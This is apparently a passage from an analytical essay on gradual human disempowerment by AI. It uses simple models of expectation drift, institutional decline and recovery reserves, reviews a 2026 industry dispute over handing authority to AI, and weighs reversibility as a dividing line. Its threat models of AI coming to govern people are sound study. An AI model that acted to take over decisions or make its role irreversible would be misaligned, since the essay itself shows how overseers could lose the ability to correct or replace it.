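If people's influence and expectations both start at 1, influence falls by v a year, and expectations adjust toward current influence at a yearly rate k, the gap between the two levels off at v/k. When v is 0.02 and k is 0.2, the gap never exceeds 0.1. If people protest only when the gap passes 0.15, they can lose all their influence over 50 years without protesting. If influence falls by 0.05 a year instead, protests start after about four and a half years, when influence is still 0.77. Nobody has measured these rates, but the example shows how a slow loss could fail to provoke the resistance that a faster one would.

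Researchers could counter this by asking people the same questions every year and comparing the answers with a fixed record, instead of asking whether they are satisfied. The record would reveal a change but not whether the change was bad. Culture shapes what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues note that many past societies would have found modern Western ideas of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A fixed standard also risks what *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* calls "value lock-in", where AI systems built around the values of 2026 might still govern people in 2050, after those values had changed.

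### When the responder is losing capacity too

Governments, courts and newspapers can't study AI from the outside, the way a fisheries agency can study a failing lake, because they are among the institutions that delegate work to AI. Even if they keep enough staff to respond, they may be busy with a more visible problem.

*Policy myopia* presents this neglect as a cause of disempowerment. In its account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make short, emotional crises seem more urgent than slow problems with worse consequences. Each crisis then uses up emergency funds and draws analysts away from long-term work. Economists who could forecast a slow decline leave because others keep interrupting them. Eventually institutions can no longer plan ahead, even when politicians ask them to.

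The paper supports this account with simulations in which institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if they have standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These times depend heavily on the assumed rate of decline. An institution that loses 8 per cent of its capacity a year has 29 per cent left after 15 years. At 4 per cent a year, the same decline takes about 31 years. An error of a few percentage points in the assumed rate could therefore change the results as much as the safeguards do.

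*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort to repair dangerous software flaws that AI had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Ball expects another emergency the next month and thinks that people will set much of AI policy during such emergencies. His experience fits the theory, but one adviser's impression of a hectic month is not a test of it. Crises can also help. Rocha and colleagues report that they have led to transformation in some places and entrenched the existing system in others.

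*Policy myopia* proposes protecting slow work from sudden demands with prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change. It also proposes reserving some high-impact decisions for human deliberation, arguing that people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. The paper acknowledges that both measures would waste resources. They would also have to be in place early, because a government that had already lost its analysts might not see the need for either measure.

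People's belief that they can decide their own future may matter as much as budgets. Rocha and colleagues describe a study of 40 Arctic cases, seven of which were successful transformations. One was Húsavík in Iceland, where the community moved from fishing and whaling to ecotourism. A strong sense of self-determination was an important factor in their success. Seven cases are few, but if the finding holds for AI, disempowerment would weaken a quality that people need to reverse it.

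### No unaffected place to recover from

Damaged ecosystems often recover with help from healthy neighbours. A dying coral reef, for example, can regrow from larvae that drift in from other reefs. Rocha and colleagues warn that if too many reefs in a region are overgrown by algae, too few larvae remain for any of them to regenerate. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, which could similarly leave too few unaffected societies to help the others recover.

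Ecologists have a simple equation for a species that lives in scattered patches. Applied to institutions, let p be the share that people still control. Institutions lose human control at a rate f, and the others help them regain it at a rate h:

dp/dt = h · p · (1 − p) − f · p.

If f is less than h, the share under human control settles at 1 − f/h. With h = 0.10 a year and f = 0.05, half of the institutions stay under human control. With f = 0.09, only a tenth do. If f is 0.10 or more, the share shrinks towards zero, and the last institutions have no others to help them.

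In this model, a reserve of protected institutions can also preserve some human control. When f is 0.15, human control would normally end everywhere. But if strict laws protect a tenth of institutions from losing it, those institutions keep helping others to recover, and the total under human control settles at about 21 per cent. Countries that delegated less to AI could act as such a reserve if they could withstand the competitive disadvantage.

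A reserve would restore skill more easily than leverage. Foreign surgeons could retrain a hospital's staff, but foreign voters cannot remove another country's government. Distance may also offer little protection from AI, because a few companies can sell the same models almost everywhere at once.

### Is handing over decisions always a loss?

So far, the argument has treated lost influence as harmful. Some people in the AI industry disagree, and the dispute became public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, provided this can happen safely. They reason that once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than people, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even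 unethical. They compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are clearly safer.

Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic responded that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

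Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but sees clear benefits in many cases of letting it drive cars, design drugs or write software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

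Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such limits could give institutions more time to adjust, but they would not restrict how much people delegate to existing AI.

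Others in the industry regard a handover as inevitable or the lesser evil. Ball, who rejects the idea, says that people in the industry share an intuition that it will happen, whether or not they think it would be good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an unnamed employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. His remark alone doesn't show how common this view is.

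All these companies sell systems that people delegate work to, so each has a commercial interest in how the public sees the issue. Their positions are also closer than the argument suggests. All the executives quoted here want AI to do more work, and none openly calls for it to govern people.

Amodei's distinction between giving AI tasks and letting it govern is useful, but it can become hard to apply as tasks accumulate. A benefits agency might let AI check claims, then choose which claims to investigate, then draft the rules on evidence. Each is a task, but after the third the AI would largely determine who receives support without anyone having decided to let it govern.

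Reversibility, which is central to the definition of permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is a better dividing line. Saving more lives is a reason to use a better system, but it rarely requires giving up the ability to stop using it. Suppose an AI prevents 1,000 deaths a year, and keeping enough trained people to replace it would reduce that number to 950. A health service could then keep 95 per cent of the benefit and still be able to stop using the AI.

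Some people may think even those 50 lives are too many to lose. If self-determination matters only for its results, permanently transferring control to a reliably better decision-maker could be right. If it also matters for its own sake, as Amodei's statement implies, people may be entitled to keep control even if they decide somewhat worse. Even those who care only about results have a reason to keep the transfer reversible, because the AI might turn out to be worse than it seemed.

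### What better measurement could repair

Better measurement can help where researchers have been tracking the wrong things. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Researchers could use these figures to detect a loss of human influence even when the economy is booming. The table leaves out the statistical obstacles to detecting a decline and covers only the problems that would remain with good data.

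| Problem | Could better measurement repair it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy institution hides people's loss of influence | Largely, by testing whether named groups can still change its decisions | A political choice of whose influence to protect |
| Expectations fall along with influence | Largely, by using a fixed record of earlier expectations | Disagreement over whether the change is a loss |
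| Crises distract from slow decline | Partly, by publishing slow indicators on a fixed schedule | Governments could still ignore them |
| Institutions stop needing people | No, though it could show the loss of leverage early | People would need new sources of power, such as enforceable rights |
| No unaffected region remains | No, though it could show which institutions still work without AI | Someone would have to protect a reserve in time |
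| People disagree about giving up control for good | No, though it could show whether a decision is still reversible | A choice between values |
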